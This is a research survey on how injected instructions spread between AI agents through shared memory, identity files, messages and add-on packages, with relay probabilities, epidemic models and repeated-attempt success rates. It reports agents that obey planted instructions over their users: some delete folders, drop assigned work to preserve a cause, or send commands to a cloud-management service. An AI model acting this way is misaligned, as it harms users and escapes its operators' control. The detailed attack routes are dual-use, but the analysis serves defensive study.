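An agent that reads an injected instruction may ignore it, obey it, or pass it to another agent without obeying it. Researchers have measured these outcomes by planting instructions in small groups of agents and tracking how the instructions spread. In many of these experiments, one web page or one short conversation was enough to pass an instruction on.

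### Read, stored, relayed, executed

Wang divided the path from a poisoned page to a harmful action into four stages, and searched for the planted code at each stage. The 950 runs covered five models and included some controls without an attack. Reading means that the code appears in something a tool returns to the first agent. Storing means that the first agent writes the code into shared memory. Relay is complete when the second agent reads that memory, and execution when the code appears in an outgoing message. An instruction must get through every stage, so its overall chance is a product:

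P(read) × P(stored, if read) × P(relayed, if stored) × P(executed, if relayed)

If the four steps have chances of 90%, 50%, 80% and 50%, the instruction reaches an outgoing message in 18% of runs. A defender who knows only the 18% figure can't tell whether to work on the agent that writes the summaries or the one that sends the email.

Contacts and infections therefore need separate counts. Claude Sonnet 4.5 read the planted web page in all 20 of its relay runs and never stored the code, so it had 20 contacts and passed nothing on. GPT-5-mini also had an infection rate of zero when Wang planted instructions in PDF files, but it did not open the files in any of its 18 runs. It had no contacts, so the runs did not test its resistance.

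The chance of success also depends on how the text arrives. DeepSeek Chat followed the instruction in all eight runs when it came in a tool's response, but in none of 24 when it was already in a memory record. Wang suggests that the model treats live tool responses as more trustworthy than stored records. That can't be the full explanation, because in the relay runs the second DeepSeek agent read the code from memory and sent it out every time. Perhaps the first agent's rewording made the second more likely to follow the instruction. The second agent may also have simply copied the code into a legitimate report, which Wang's measure counts as execution.

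The agent that writes a note may matter as much as the agent that reads it. In a small pilot, Wang had one agent summarise a poisoned PDF in shared memory and another send a report based on the summary. Wang ran each pair three times.

| Writer | Reader | Code reached shared memory | Reader sent it out |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o-mini | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| DeepSeek Chat | GPT-4o-mini | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
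| GPT-4o-mini | DeepSeek Chat | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-4o-mini | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

GPT-4o-mini did not act on its own summaries but did act on DeepSeek's, possibly because DeepSeek kept the original wording. Claude Haiku kept the instruction out of memory when writing but usually acted on it when reading. These rates could be far off, since two successes in three runs are compatible with a true rate from 21% to 94%. If the pattern holds, first-contact probability depends on the combination of writer, reader and channel, so no single figure can describe a model.

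### A team that keeps talking

Papadopoulos and colleagues measured spread in two settings. One was the six-agent coding team described earlier. The seeded agent could only send messages, while its five teammates could also write files and run commands. Teammates saw new messages at the start of their turns. At the end, the researchers warned each teammate that its context was about to disappear and gave it one more turn to save whatever it considered important.

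The two mostly harmless causes (whale welfare and AI welfare) spread more easily than the two harmful ones (one country's dominance and AI dominance over humans). AI dominance spread among agents running DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen 3.5 32B and Gemini 3 Flash, but not among those running Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 or GPT-5.4. Some infected Gemini agents dropped their coding work and left files meant to preserve the cause. More dangerous steps were rare, but in one of 20 trials, agents sent commands to a service that manages their cloud machine.

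Papadopoulos and colleagues note that constant communication can reinforce an idea in this setting, and that the seeded agent made many of the conversions itself. Their final counts don't show how much the repetition contributed to those conversions.

### Brief meetings with nothing remembered in between

The other setting was a chain of meetings between pairs of agents, each with its own computer. An agent carrying the instruction met one that had never seen it, and each had ten turns to talk or work. The researchers then wiped both contexts. A newly infected agent started its next meeting with only its files, so it could pass the instruction on only if it had saved it and then acted on what it had saved. The researchers ran a fixed number of meetings at each hop, divided among the agents infected at the previous hop.

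Some instructions in the chain promoted the same causes as before. Others called for one of four actions, ranging from leaving an advertisement in a text file to deleting the user's files. An automated search tried many versions of each instruction and kept those that spread best. For all four actions, it found versions that spread among both Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash agents. A fifth goal, stealing secrets, had some success with Gemini agents but never spread among Claude agents.

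For the action instructions, Papadopoulos and colleagues recorded whether each failed meeting was due to the carrier or the target. The outcome depended heavily on where the carrier had saved the instruction. The software automatically loaded each agent's identity file at the start of every session, but the agent had to open its other files itself.

| Carrier | Target infected | Carrier failed to pass it on | Target did not adopt it |
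|---|---|---|---|
| The seeded agent | 61% | 1% | 38% |
| Later carriers, instruction in the identity file | 55% | 23% | 22% |
| Later carriers, instruction in another file | 17% | 68% | 14% |

The success rate in the last row is only 17%, mostly because those carriers never passed the instruction on to most of their targets, so it overstates how resistant the targets were. When those carriers did pass it on, their targets adopted it about 55% of the time, compared with 71% for carriers that had it in the identity file and 62% for the seeded agent.

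About 88% of later carriers had the instruction in the identity file, so the average chance of infection per meeting was roughly 50%. According to Papadopoulos and colleagues, an instruction with a chance p of infection per meeting tends to spread exponentially in a large network if each carrier meets more than 1/p others. At 50%, that is more than two agents. The model of Dodds and Watts has the same growth condition, but here the rate is measured.

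The rule also shows that finding no cases in a small sample doesn't rule out spread. Wang saw no planted code reach shared memory in 40 relay runs with Claude models, but that result is compatible with a true rate of up to 8%. At that rate, an instruction could still spread among agents that each pass text to 13 others.

Agents in the chain often exchanged four or more messages per meeting, so a meeting is not quite a single contact. If four messages each had an independent 16% chance of converting the target, the meeting would have a 50% chance. In the typical successful meeting, however, the carrier opened with conversation and then sent the full instruction, which the target saved. The target did not need a series of separate appeals from different agents, though it may have needed the opening conversation.

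### What survives the journey

An instruction can keep spreading after it has lost its original meaning. To test for this, Papadopoulos and colleagues followed some causes for up to ten hops and questioned the infected agents about their views. In several chains, the infection rate held steady while support for the original cause faded. A message about the superiority of American technology became one about depending on a particular kind of computer system. A message about AI rights kept only the idea that agents should take one another seriously.

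The message drifted for two reasons. Agents merged it with the helpful personality already described in their identity files, and each agent that retold it in its own words tended to make it milder. Instructions that agents copied word for word changed much less. Researchers who measure spread therefore have to state what they are counting. In this case, counting only the agents that still held the original view would have shown the outbreak dying out, while counting agents that passed on any version of the message would have shown it still spreading.

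### Who catches it, and when

Susceptibility also varied by model in the chain, but the pattern differed from the one in the coding team. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was immune to the action instructions. Even the seeded agent removed the instruction from its identity file and warned its partner. Gemini 3.1 Pro was also very resistant, but less so when its identity file was empty. GPT-5.4, which had rejected AI dominance in the coding team, was about as susceptible to the action instructions as Claude Haiku 4.5. Neither a model's general ability nor its resistance to one kind of content reliably predicted how susceptible it would be.

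The rates also depended on the agents' circumstances. Agents with an empty identity file were easier to infect. Agents with coding tasks spread the instruction less, mostly because carriers focused on their leftover work and forgot to mention it. This is another case where a failed relay could be mistaken for resistance. Targets were more suspicious of what they read when the prompt presented the meeting as taking place on a social network.

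The most effective protection was one short paragraph in the agent's instructions. It warned about ideas that spread themselves, and told the agent not to comply if anyone asked it to do something and pass the request on. No action instruction spread to agents that had this warning, and some of them persuaded the carrier to delete its copy. The researchers then repeated their search against Claude Haiku agents that had the warning, and after more than 150 attempts, no version had spread further than one hop. All of these instructions included an explicit request to pass them on, which is what the warning describes, so the result may not extend to an attack that spreads without one.

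Spread through public posts was much harder. Papadopoulos and colleagues built a local imitation of Moltbook and searched for text that would spread there through posts alone, but found none. Unrelated posts diluted the instruction, and reposts by infected agents never carried it further. They also examined about 700,000 real Moltbook posts, after removing a large spam campaign, and found around 2,000 attempts to start something self-propagating. A handful of accounts produced most of the apparent outbreaks. In the most prominent one, seven accounts posted at matching intervals. A few other agents joined in, but there was no sign that they passed the instruction on, and activity died down soon after the seven stopped.

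Neither the coding team, where messages kept coming, nor the chain, where each pair met once, isolates the effect of an extra message. Comparing the two doesn't isolate it either, because the settings also differed in the number of agents, the agents' tasks, where they stored what they adopted, and how the researchers judged infection. The instructions also came from separate searches. When Papadopoulos and colleagues moved the coding team's versions into the chain, two failed to infect even the first target, and the researchers attributed this to the identity file that came with the new setting.

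### Stored copies and retold instructions

*AgentWorm* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested a self-copying instruction on OpenClaw, a widely used open-source program for running personal AI agents. The instruction could reach a new agent through a web page, an add-on package, or a direct message. A trial counted as a success only if the target saved the instruction in its configuration, carried out the planted action after a restart, and then passed the instruction on in an ordinary conversation.

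Of the 2,250 trials, 63% succeeded, ranging from 40% with Kimi-K2.5 to 84% with Minimax-M2.5. Each trial allowed up to three attempts on the same agent. The first attempt succeeded 22% of the time with Kimi and 62% with Minimax, and even one attempt could last eight turns.

The stages did not always occur together. Kimi agents saved the instruction in 65% of trials and passed it on in 55%, but carried out the planted action in only 48%. Zhang and colleagues call agents that spread the instruction without executing it "asymptomatic carriers". In tests with four of the five models, restricting which commands agents could run cut execution to zero, but agents still saved the instruction 75% of the time and passed it on 70% of the time. An operator who looked only for harmful actions would have concluded that the attack was over. Isolating the agents' file changes in a temporary container stopped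 all three stages, because nothing the agents saved lasted beyond the session.

To measure spread over longer distances, Zhang and colleagues ran 90 chains of up to five hops, apparently with Minimax, their default model and the most compliant of the five. The table compares the results with how often infected Minimax agents passed the instruction on in the main trials.

| Route | Passed on in the main trials | Success per hop in chains | Mean chain length (maximum 5) |
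|---|---|---|---|
| Web page | 87% | 86% | 4.1 |
| Add-on package | 97% | 96% | 4.8 |
| Direct message | 99% | 74% | 3.0 |

With the first two routes, agents shared a pointer to a stored text, so the fifth agent received the same words as the first. With direct messages, each agent had to write the instruction out again. An order from a coordinator became a suggestion from a peer, and the details grew vaguer. As a result, direct messages were the most successful route at the start but the least successful over several hops.

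The chance per hop may also have changed along the chain. If direct messages had a constant 74% chance at every hop, the average chain would complete only 2.2 of its five hops. The reported average of 3.0 suggests that early hops succeeded more often than late ones, unless that average counts the seeded agent. A falling chance matters for the 1/p rule because an instruction may spread easily at first, but then the chance per hop can drop too low for the spread to keep growing.

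Warnings were much less effective here than in the experiments by Papadopoulos and colleagues. Three increasingly specific sets of safety instructions, taken from advice that OpenClaw users share, reduced the attack's overall success rate from 65% to 55%, 53% and 37%. The two studies used different models, and the attacker here had several attempts. Zhang and colleagues also found that agents often read the safety rule and the planted instruction in the same configuration file, gave them equal authority, and followed whichever was more concrete. A warning probably works best when it describes the attack closely and the agent reads it before adopting the planted instruction.

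### From Agent Smith to GPT-Red

The idea of treating such attacks as epidemics is older than most of these measurements. In 2024, Gu, Zheng and colleagues published *Agent Smith*, in which they simulated up to a million agents that could process images as well as text. The agents chatted in random pairs, and the attackers placed one manipulated image in the memory of a single agent. In each round, half the agents asked questions and half answered, and the image could pass only from the asker to the answerer. If c is the share of agents infected, β the chance that a chat with an infected asker passes the infection on, and γ the chance that an infected agent recovers, the change in one round is

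βc(1 − c)/2 − γc

The outbreak grows from a small start only if β is more than twice γ, and the infected share of agents then settles at 1 − 2γ/β. If β is 80% and γ is 10%, three quarters of the agents end up infected. If β is still 80% but γ is 40% or more, the infection dies out. The model has no reinforcement, because β stays the same however many infected partners an agent has already met.

Papadopoulos and colleagues point out that in *Agent Smith*, and in later work such as Lee and Tiwari's, a shared or searchable memory stored incoming material unchanged. The surrounding software copied it, so no agent had to be persuaded to keep or repeat anything. The later experiments with the chain of meetings and the direct-message route of *AgentWorm* both require an agent to decide to save an instruction and then raise it with another agent.

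Zhang and colleagues put their measured rates into a similar epidemic model of 40,000 agents, each in contact with five others per cycle. With Minimax, each carrier would infect 5 × 0.84 = 4.2 others per cycle at the start. Even with Kimi, 95% of agents would end up infected if operators cleaned up 5% of infections per cycle, and 37% if they cleaned up half. These projections assume that every agent runs the same model and that all contacts are equally effective, and they use the success rates after up to three attempts. With Kimi's first-attempt rate of 22%, a carrier would infect only 1.1 others per cycle at the start. If operators cleaned up half of infections per cycle, the outbreak would barely sustain itself, with about 7% of agents infected instead of 37%. Zhang and colleagues expect real outbreaks to be slower, because other messages would distract the agents and people might notice.

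In September 2026, OpenAI provided evidence that current commercial models can copy injections. It had been testing its models with an automated attacker called GPT-Red, which it says works much like a human tester, sending a prompt, observing the response and trying again. According to *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections* (Cross, 2026), the company reported that some injections led an agent both to carry out a planted task and to copy the injection into its own output, such as an email, a file or a code comment. In one simulated case, an agent deleted a folder of reports before copying the attack into a file.

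The email and file cases involved research versions of GPT-5.4-mini, as CBINEWS's *AI版蠕虫攻击现身* (2026), a Chinese trade-press report, also notes. In a more elaborate case on the workplace chat service Slack, GPT-5.5 was both attacker and target, so GPT-Red did not find every example. OpenAI said it had seen no effects outside simulated tool calls, and it now trains future models against this kind of attack. Cross adds that the published examples show one agent reproducing an injection, not a chain of agents infecting one another. No success rates are given for these examples, so they show that the copying can happen but not that an outbreak could sustain itself.

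### What a first success rules out

In the chain of meetings, an agent had about a 50% chance of adopting an instruction after meeting a single carrier. That chance would be zero if agents needed two sources. *AgentWorm* reports a similar result for several other models. Wang's relay runs come closest to a strict test, because the first agent read one web page and the second read one note. With GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek, the planted code still reached the outgoing report every time. Reinforcement was not necessary for spread in any of these cases.

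In the model of Dodds and Watts, an injected instruction does not need a critical mass of carriers if a single dose succeeds at least half the time. A single carrier could then start an outbreak if it met enough other agents.

Reinforcement may still help. An agent that adopts an instruction half the time at the first meeting might adopt it 80% of the time at a second, or only 20%, and a chain in which every target is new can't show which. The choice of instructions also limits the conclusion, because the search by Papadopoulos and colleagues scored candidates for the chain on how well they crossed two hops of brief meetings. An instruction that worked only after three exposures would have scored badly and been dropped, so the remaining instructions can't show how common such instructions are.

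## What happens when the same agent meets the instruction again

An agent that has resisted an instruction once may be more likely to follow it on a second contact, or it may have learned to resist. The chain of meetings couldn't show which, because every target in it was new. A small experiment from October 2026 tested repeated contact directly.

### A prompt repeated up to 15 times

In *An Exploration of Attacks on AI Agent Systems*, Qiao, Cabilangan and colleagues (2026) built a small team of agents on Llama 3 8B, an open-weight model. A root agent passed each request to one of two sub-agents. One of these held a secret key and had orders not to reveal it. The researchers told the root agent to have that sub-agent ignore its orders. A single request failed in all five trials, but when they repeated it up to 15 times, they obtained the key in three of five trials. They conclude that repetition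 can overcome an agent's instructions.

Fifteen independent tries would produce the same result. If each try has a 5.9% chance of success, at least one of the 15 succeeds 60% of the time, or in three trials out of five. At that rate, five single tries would all fail 74% of the time. Simple contagion therefore accounts for both results without reinforcement.

The test could not have detected reinforcement. The table shows three processes in which the first try has a 6% chance of success. On later tries, the chance is lower in one process, the same in another and higher in the third.

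| Effect of failed tries on later ones | Chance at each later try | Success within 15 tries | Chance of exactly 3 successes in 5 trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less effective | 3% | 39% | 22% |
| None | 6% | 60% | 35% |
| More effective | 9% | 75% | 26% |

The observed result would be unremarkable under any of them.

Qiao and colleagues also don't say whether the repeats shared one conversation. If each repeat began a new one, the agents had no record of the earlier tries, so every contact was in effect a first contact. In a shared conversation, the agents could read their own refusals each time. The description would even fit one message containing the request 15 times, which is a single contact. The paper also doesn't report at which try the three successes came, which would help because reinforcement would push them towards the end of the run.

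The test also differs from an injection because the request came from the user, so no agent had to mistake a document for a command. For the request to succeed, the root agent had to pass it on and the other agent had to obey it. Repetition may only have given the root agent more chances to pass it on.

Wording could matter as much as repetition. In another test on the same kind of team, a single request to read a protected file succeeded in two of five trials. When the request also included an assurance that the file was harmless, it succeeded in all five.

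### Many attempts on agents that remember nothing

The simplest case is a model that gets the same text again with no record of the first time. Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar (*Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component*, 2026) asked a very small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, to summarise documents containing a planted request to use a tool. They ran each of 174 prompts twice. The two runs of a prompt were nearly independent, with a dispersion ratio of 1.24, where 1 would mean they were no more alike than runs of different prompts.

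The most effective phrasing worked about half the time. Aljumaily and colleagues calculated from this that at least one of ten attempts would succeed 99.6% of the time, or 93.6% if the attacker kept resending one prompt. Resending does worse because a weaker-than-average prompt stays weak each time it is sent. Both figures are projections from two runs per prompt, but they show that the independence formula may need little correction when nothing carries over from one attempt to the next.

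AI companies have begun to publish similar figures for commercial models. The table compares them with the predictions of the formula for independent contacts, using the success rate at one attempt as the chance per contact. The figures for Claude Opus 4.5 come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. Those for Opus 4.6, which was tested as an agent that operates a computer screen, come from the news site VentureBeat. The rest come from Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1, a report on the model's abilities and risks published in September 2026. The tests differ, so each row can be compared only with its own prediction.

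| Model | One attempt | Number of attempts | Reported success | Independent prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 63% | 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, without safeguards | 17.8% | 200 | 78.6% | almost 100% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 10 | 4.9% | 5.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 15 | 6.5% | 8.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 10 | 3.6% | 3.9% |
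| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 15 | 4.8% | 5.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 10 | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 15 | 1.0% | 1.5% |

Every reported figure is below the prediction. Rounding could explain the difference for Fable 5.1, since a true rate of 0.07% would also round to 0.1% and would fit both results. It can't explain the shortfall at 15 attempts for Fable 5 or Opus 5, and at 100 or more attempts the gap is very large. The first attempt against Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time. Among cases where no earlier attempt had succeeded, the average chance of success per attempt was about 3.9% from the second attempt to the tenth and 0.65% from the eleventh to the hundredth.

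The newest results mostly stop at 15 attempts or run to 200. However, a summary called *Prompt Injection Robustness* gives a later figure for 100 attempts on Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic released to selected organisations in April 2026. The success rate was 0.1% after one attempt and still near zero after 100. If the attempts were independent, it would have reached 9.5%. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, from late September, reports that the model matched or beat Opus 5 on every injection test. Models from other companies were more vulnerable in the test that covered Fable 5.1. Within 15 attempts, attacks succeeded 9.2% of the time against the best of them, Gemini 3.7 Flash, and between 24% and 53% of the time against most of them.

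### Why the curves flatten

Each attempt is a separate run of the same scenario, so the agent in the hundredth has no memory of the other 99. The falling chance of success per attempt therefore does not show that models grow wary of an attack they have seen before. Some scenarios are much easier to attack than others, and the easy ones are compromised first, just as easily persuaded agents are, which leaves the harder ones for later attempts.

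In a test described in Anthropic's system card, an automated attacker built by the security firm Gray Swan made 200 attempts in each of 14 scenarios where Opus 5 operated a computer. Five of the 2,800 attempts succeeded, all in the same scenario. If every scenario had been equally vulnerable, the odds against all five falling in one scenario would have been more than 38,000 to one. In a coding test, the attacker succeeded against Claude Sonnet 5 in 0.3% of attempts. Those successes occurred in only seven of the 40 scenarios, compared with about 18 expected if all had been equally vulnerable.

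Part of this clustering may come from the attacker, which refines its texts and may reuse one that works. Attempts also continue after a success, so the 0.3% includes attempts on scenarios that the attacker had already broken. It is an average success rate and can't be used as a repeat-contact probability.

Aljumaily and colleagues provide a cleaner case because they calculated success over several attempts by assuming that attempts at the same task were independent. With a larger Qwen model and a warning in its prompt, a single attempt succeeded 77% of the time, and at least one of ten attempts succeeded 85% of the time. The simple formula, which applies the 77% rate to every task, would give almost 100% for ten attempts. The difference comes entirely from variation between tasks.

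The text usually changes between attempts too. Gray Swan's benchmark for the Fable 5.1 comparison contains 1,804 different attacks, chosen because they worked on several models. They came from public competitions like the one in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), where 464 people made over 271,000 attempts on 13 models. About 3.2% succeeded, ranging from 0.5% on the most resistant model to 8.5% on the least. Participants could see the whole conversation, so they could use what had gone wrong in one attempt when writing a later one.

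Rewriting can make later attempts much stronger. In *IterInject* (2026), a program revised each injection after seeing how the agent had responded. Of its 635 successes against four models, 616 were in cases where the original text alone had not worked. The agent was responding to a better text rather than to repetition of the same one, so these successes are not an example of reinforcement.

These curves therefore show how far an attacker gets by persisting, which matters to anyone who runs thousands of agents. Long runs of failed attacks also need careful interpretation. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) discusses an email assistant running on Opus 4.6 that withstood about 6,000 injection attempts, and warns that this is no guarantee against future attacks. If all the attempts were equally likely to succeed, the record would still be compatible with a success rate of 0.05% per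 attempt, and at that rate another 6,000 attempts would have a 95% chance of at least one success. When the same model operated a computer through its screen, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time.

### Repeated phrases on Moltbook

Agents that post on a social network can carry some memory from one contact to the next. Yee and Koh (2026) analysed three weeks of posts from Moltbook, covering 90,704 agents, in *Benchmarking Emergent Coordination in Large-Scale LLM Populations*. They looked for phrases of two to five words used by at least two agents, treating the earliest post as the source and later users as adopters, and found 10,323 cascades.

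They then estimated how the chance of adoption depends on the number of exposures, x, with a logistic regression, which models the logarithm of the odds:

log-odds of adoption = −4.88 + 0.328x − 0.0074x²

The probability is 1 / (1 + e^(−log-odds)). The last column of the table shows the cumulative adoption expected if every exposure independently had a 1.04% chance of leading to adoption, the fitted value for one exposure.

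| Exposures | Probability from the regression | Independent prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 2 | 1.4% | 2.1% |
| 5 | 3.2% | 5.1% |
| 10 | 8.8% | 9.9% |
| 15 | 16% | 14% |
| 20 | 22% | 19% |
| 30 | 15% | 27% |

Yee and Koh call this pattern saturation because the squared term is negative, so each exposure adds less to the log-odds than the one before. But the probability of adoption rises at an increasing rate for about a dozen exposures before it flattens. The second exposure adds 0.4 percentage points and the thirteenth adds 1.6. The curve starts below the prediction under independence and overtakes it at about 12 exposures. If the regression instead gives the chance of adopting *at* each exposure, independence predicts a constant 1%, and the rise looks even more like reinforcement. The fall after 22 exposures may be an artefact, since a curve with a negative squared term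 must eventually turn down.

A second analysis gave the opposite result. Yee and Koh used a Cox model, a standard tool in medical research for estimating what speeds up or delays an event, and found that each additional exposure went with a 47% lower rate of adoption. At that pace, the rate after ten exposures would be about 0.3% of the rate after one. In the regression, the probability of adoption after ten exposures is more than eight times as high as after one.

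The two estimates can't both describe how an individual agent responds to repetition, but each could arise even if repetition had no effect. The Cox model compares agents that have not yet used the phrase, and those that have seen it often without using it probably have little interest in it. In the regression, agents in busy discussions may both see a phrase more often and write more, which gives them more chances to use it. The samples also differ, since the Cox model used only 100 cascades and 43% of its observations were adoptions (123,590 of 286,125), while the regression's baseline is below 1%.

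Yee and Koh suggest that familiarity may suppress adoption when the same source keeps repeating itself. But neither model includes the number of sources, so the results can't separate the effect of a repetitive source from that of an unpersuasive phrase. The archive also records what agents posted but not what they read, a weakness it shares with the Digg data.

Even if the result were firm, we could learn little from it about injected instructions. Yee and Koh classify 97% of the cascades as memes or shared text, 3% as skills and only six as changes in behaviour. They count 8.6 million adoptions in about 2.7 million interactions, so a single post must often count as adopting several phrases. The regression gives a 0.75% chance of adoption with no exposure, nearly three quarters of the chance after one exposure. Much of the counted adoption may be agents independently using the same few words.

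### What an earlier contact leaves behind

In the simplest case, the agent meets the instruction again because it stays in the context after the first contact, and the model processes it each time it continues the text. If each pass were a new, independent chance to obey, longer runs would be more dangerous. At 10% per turn, for example, the injection's chance of success would rise from 27% over three turns to 52% over seven.

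Rashidi (2026), in *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents*, found that attacks on GPT-4o-mini and Claude Haiku succeeded about equally often whether the agents had up to three, five or seven turns. Some agents may have finished before reaching the limit, but the result doesn't support the idea that an instruction becomes more effective just by staying in an agent's context.

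The timing of the instruction mattered much more. Removing injections from only the first tool result would have prevented 67% of the successes. This complicates any measurement of repeat contacts, because a second contact always comes later in the run than the first. An agent might resist the second contact because it has already refused once, or because it is well into its task and would have resisted any instruction that arrived so late.

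Familiarity could still make a later contact more effective if the agent mistakes repetition for agreement, as the dispatcher might when the notes and the brief contain the same planted line. Qiao and colleagues report something similar in group chats, where every agent reads the same transcript. Once one agent had broken its rules, others often did too. But when one agent revealed a secret, the other two didn't repeat it. Usman and Williamson's comparison of one hostile account with four also gives little reason to expect a large effect, at least when agents don't see the messages side by side.

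A remembered refusal could have the opposite effect, because another refusal is a natural continuation of a context that already contains one. None of the tests above compares agents that can read their earlier refusal with agents that can't, so the size of this effect is unknown. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert's peer-pressure experiment comes closest, because its agents could read their previous answer and still changed it when enough peers disagreed. Models can therefore depart from an earlier answer, but changing an answer to a yes-or-no question is very different from obeying a stranger's command.

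An agent that recognises an attack should be protected against more versions of it than one that only refuses the request. If it has noted why it refused, it can apply the same reason to a reworded version, which the other agent may treat as new. It may also warn others, as Claude Sonnet 4.6 agents did in the chain of meetings. Repetition can itself expose an attack, since 15 identical demands look odder than one. Discussing its own tests, Anthropic notes that real attackers who keep trying are more likely to be detected.

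How the agent stores the episode may determine which of these effects is stronger. Suppose the researcher in the supplier team refuses to follow the planted line, and the software later condenses the researcher's session into a short summary. If the summary records that the page contained an attempted attack, the researcher will be prepared when it next encounters the line. If the summary lists the request but leaves out the refusal, the researcher will find the line in its own notes, where it looks like part of the job.

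## Why shared memory and message queues break the independence of contacts

The formulas for simple contagion treat every contact as an independent trial. When ten agents read the same file, or one agent reads it ten times, the ten contacts may amount to only one independent trial. This dependence can look like reinforcement, because the chance of adoption appears to rise even though no agent responds more strongly to a later contact. It can also hide reinforcement, or create it by making later contacts more persuasive. The effect depends on whether the contacts share the text, the reader, the model or the origin of the copies.

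### Ten agents and one entry

Suppose ten agents read the same entry in a shared memory, and each has a 20% chance of adopting the instruction in it. On average two of them adopt it, however correlated their outcomes are, but the correlation strongly affects how far the actual number is likely to be from two.

| How the ten outcomes are related | Average number of adopters | At least one adopts | All ten adopt |
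|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 2 | 89% | about 1 in 10 million |
| Partly shared | 2 | 46% | 3.4% |
| Fully shared | 2 | 20% | 20% |

The first row follows from 1 − 0.8^10 and 0.2^10. The middle row uses the Beta(0.2, 0.8) distribution again, but for differences between entries instead of agents. In the last row, one entry in five has wording that persuades every agent, and the others persuade none.

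Sharing makes an outbreak less likely to start but much larger when it does. It also produces a pattern that looks like reinforcement. If one agent has adopted the instruction, the chance that a given teammate has too is 20% in the first row, 60% in the second and 100% in the third. An analyst who plotted adoption against the number of adopting teammates might conclude that the agents were persuading one another, although none of them had read another's output. Because teams would tend to have either no adopters or many, the analyst could even infer a critical mass.

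The same dependence makes experiments less informative than they look. Ten agents reading one entry provide about as much information as 1.8 independent agents in the middle row, and as much as one agent in the last row. Measuring the 20% accurately takes many entries, and adding readers of the same entry hardly helps.

*Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) shows that one text can infect many agents. The researchers simulated personal assistants with private memories, where text passed between assistants only when their users exchanged files. In 12 larger simulations, each with 30 assistants, three poisoned files started the spread. In one run, a file written by an infected assistant directly infected 14 others over 41 time steps. Including the assistants those 14 went on to infect, the file accounted for 22 of the run's 30 infections.

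However, assistants that read the same file did not always respond the same way. In another run, the first assistant to read a poisoned file never adopted the instruction, but three later readers did. Those three and the assistants downstream of them made up 25 of the run's 28 infections. All the assistants in that run used the same model, so the text and the model together did not determine whether a reader adopted the instruction. Real cases probably lie between the first and last rows of the table.

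### One agent reading the same entry again

If a memory entry loads at the start of every session, the agent has contact with it in every session. Later contacts give the entry new chances to influence the agent only if the outcome of the first contact was random. If the combination of wording and model determined that outcome, an agent that resisted once will resist every time.

Rereading the same entry can hide the effect of reinforcement from new sources. Suppose that rereading an entry never converts an agent, but receiving the same instruction from a new source converts half of the agents that resisted it before. If nine in ten repeat contacts are rereadings, the average chance that a repeat contact converts an agent is only 5%. An analyst who pooled all the repeats would report saturation and miss the strong effect of a second source.

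Patlan, Sheng and colleagues (2025), in *MURMUR*, studied an extreme form of rereading, in which one agent serves several groups of users in a shared channel and reads the whole transcript at every turn. An attacker posts an ordinary-looking message that sets a rule, and the agent may later apply it while working for someone else. In tests combining 111 tasks with 14 attacks, the attacks succeeded at high rates and often affected several tasks. They also attacked two real multi-user agents, Continua and ElizaOS, on their own server, where no outside users could be harmed.

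Patlan and colleagues measured persistence by taking the sessions in which an attack affected at least one task and calculating the share in which it affected at least two, at least three, and so on. This is close to a direct measure of dependence. If a session had three tasks, each with an independent 20% chance of being affected, an attack that affected at least one task would affect at least two in 21% of cases and all three in 1.6%. If all three tasks always had the same outcome, both figures would be 100%. High persistence therefore does not show that later contacts are more persuasive. In Patlan and colleagues' example, the agent adopts the rule once, as soon as the attacker posts it, and then carries it out for other users.

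An adopted instruction can last a long time. *When Malicious Instructions Persist* (2026) tested poisoned memory in coding agents after up to five harmless interactions and found no general, steady decline in the attack's success rate. In one test with Claude Code, the rate started at 83.3% and ended at 76.7%. In *Share-Borne AI Virus*, assistants that had stored the attacker's goal almost always still had it up to 15 time steps later. The saved instructions in *AgentWorm* also survived restarts.

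Memory can also turn one instruction into many copies. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Zombie Agents*, gave agents tasks that led them to a poisoned web page, followed by 20 unrelated tasks. In agents whose memory kept only recent text, ordinary injections disappeared as the memory filled up, but an instruction designed to renew itself was still there at the end. Other agents stored their experiences in a database of 3,000 entries and retrieved the most relevant ones for each task. After 300 tasks involving the poisoned page, the database held about 240 copies of the self-renewing instruction, compared with about 100 for ordinary injections. When the system retrieved 50 entries, about 23 were copies.

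An agent that reads 23 copies at once may well be more likely to obey. If so, the memory itself would be creating reinforcement. But these agents had already stored the instruction, and the experiment doesn't separate the effect of extra copies from the effect of having adopted it. The loop keeps an agent infected for longer, as a longer memory window does in the model of Dodds and Watts. The experiment doesn't show that a single contact is enough, because the agents had 300 baited tasks with one kind of memory and three with the other.

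Attack success also depends on how the memory processes its contents. Attacks succeeded about 77% of the time when agents stored their raw history, but roughly 15% of the time or less when they stored reflections or condensed lessons. The same number of visits to a poisoned page can therefore lead to very different numbers of future contacts.

### When every agent runs the same model

Ten agents that run the same model with similar instructions may all have the same weakness. In *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*, Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026) model agent failures as an epidemic. They warn, without measuring the effect, that shared prompts and model versions can make failures cluster, so their formula for independent failures is only a baseline.

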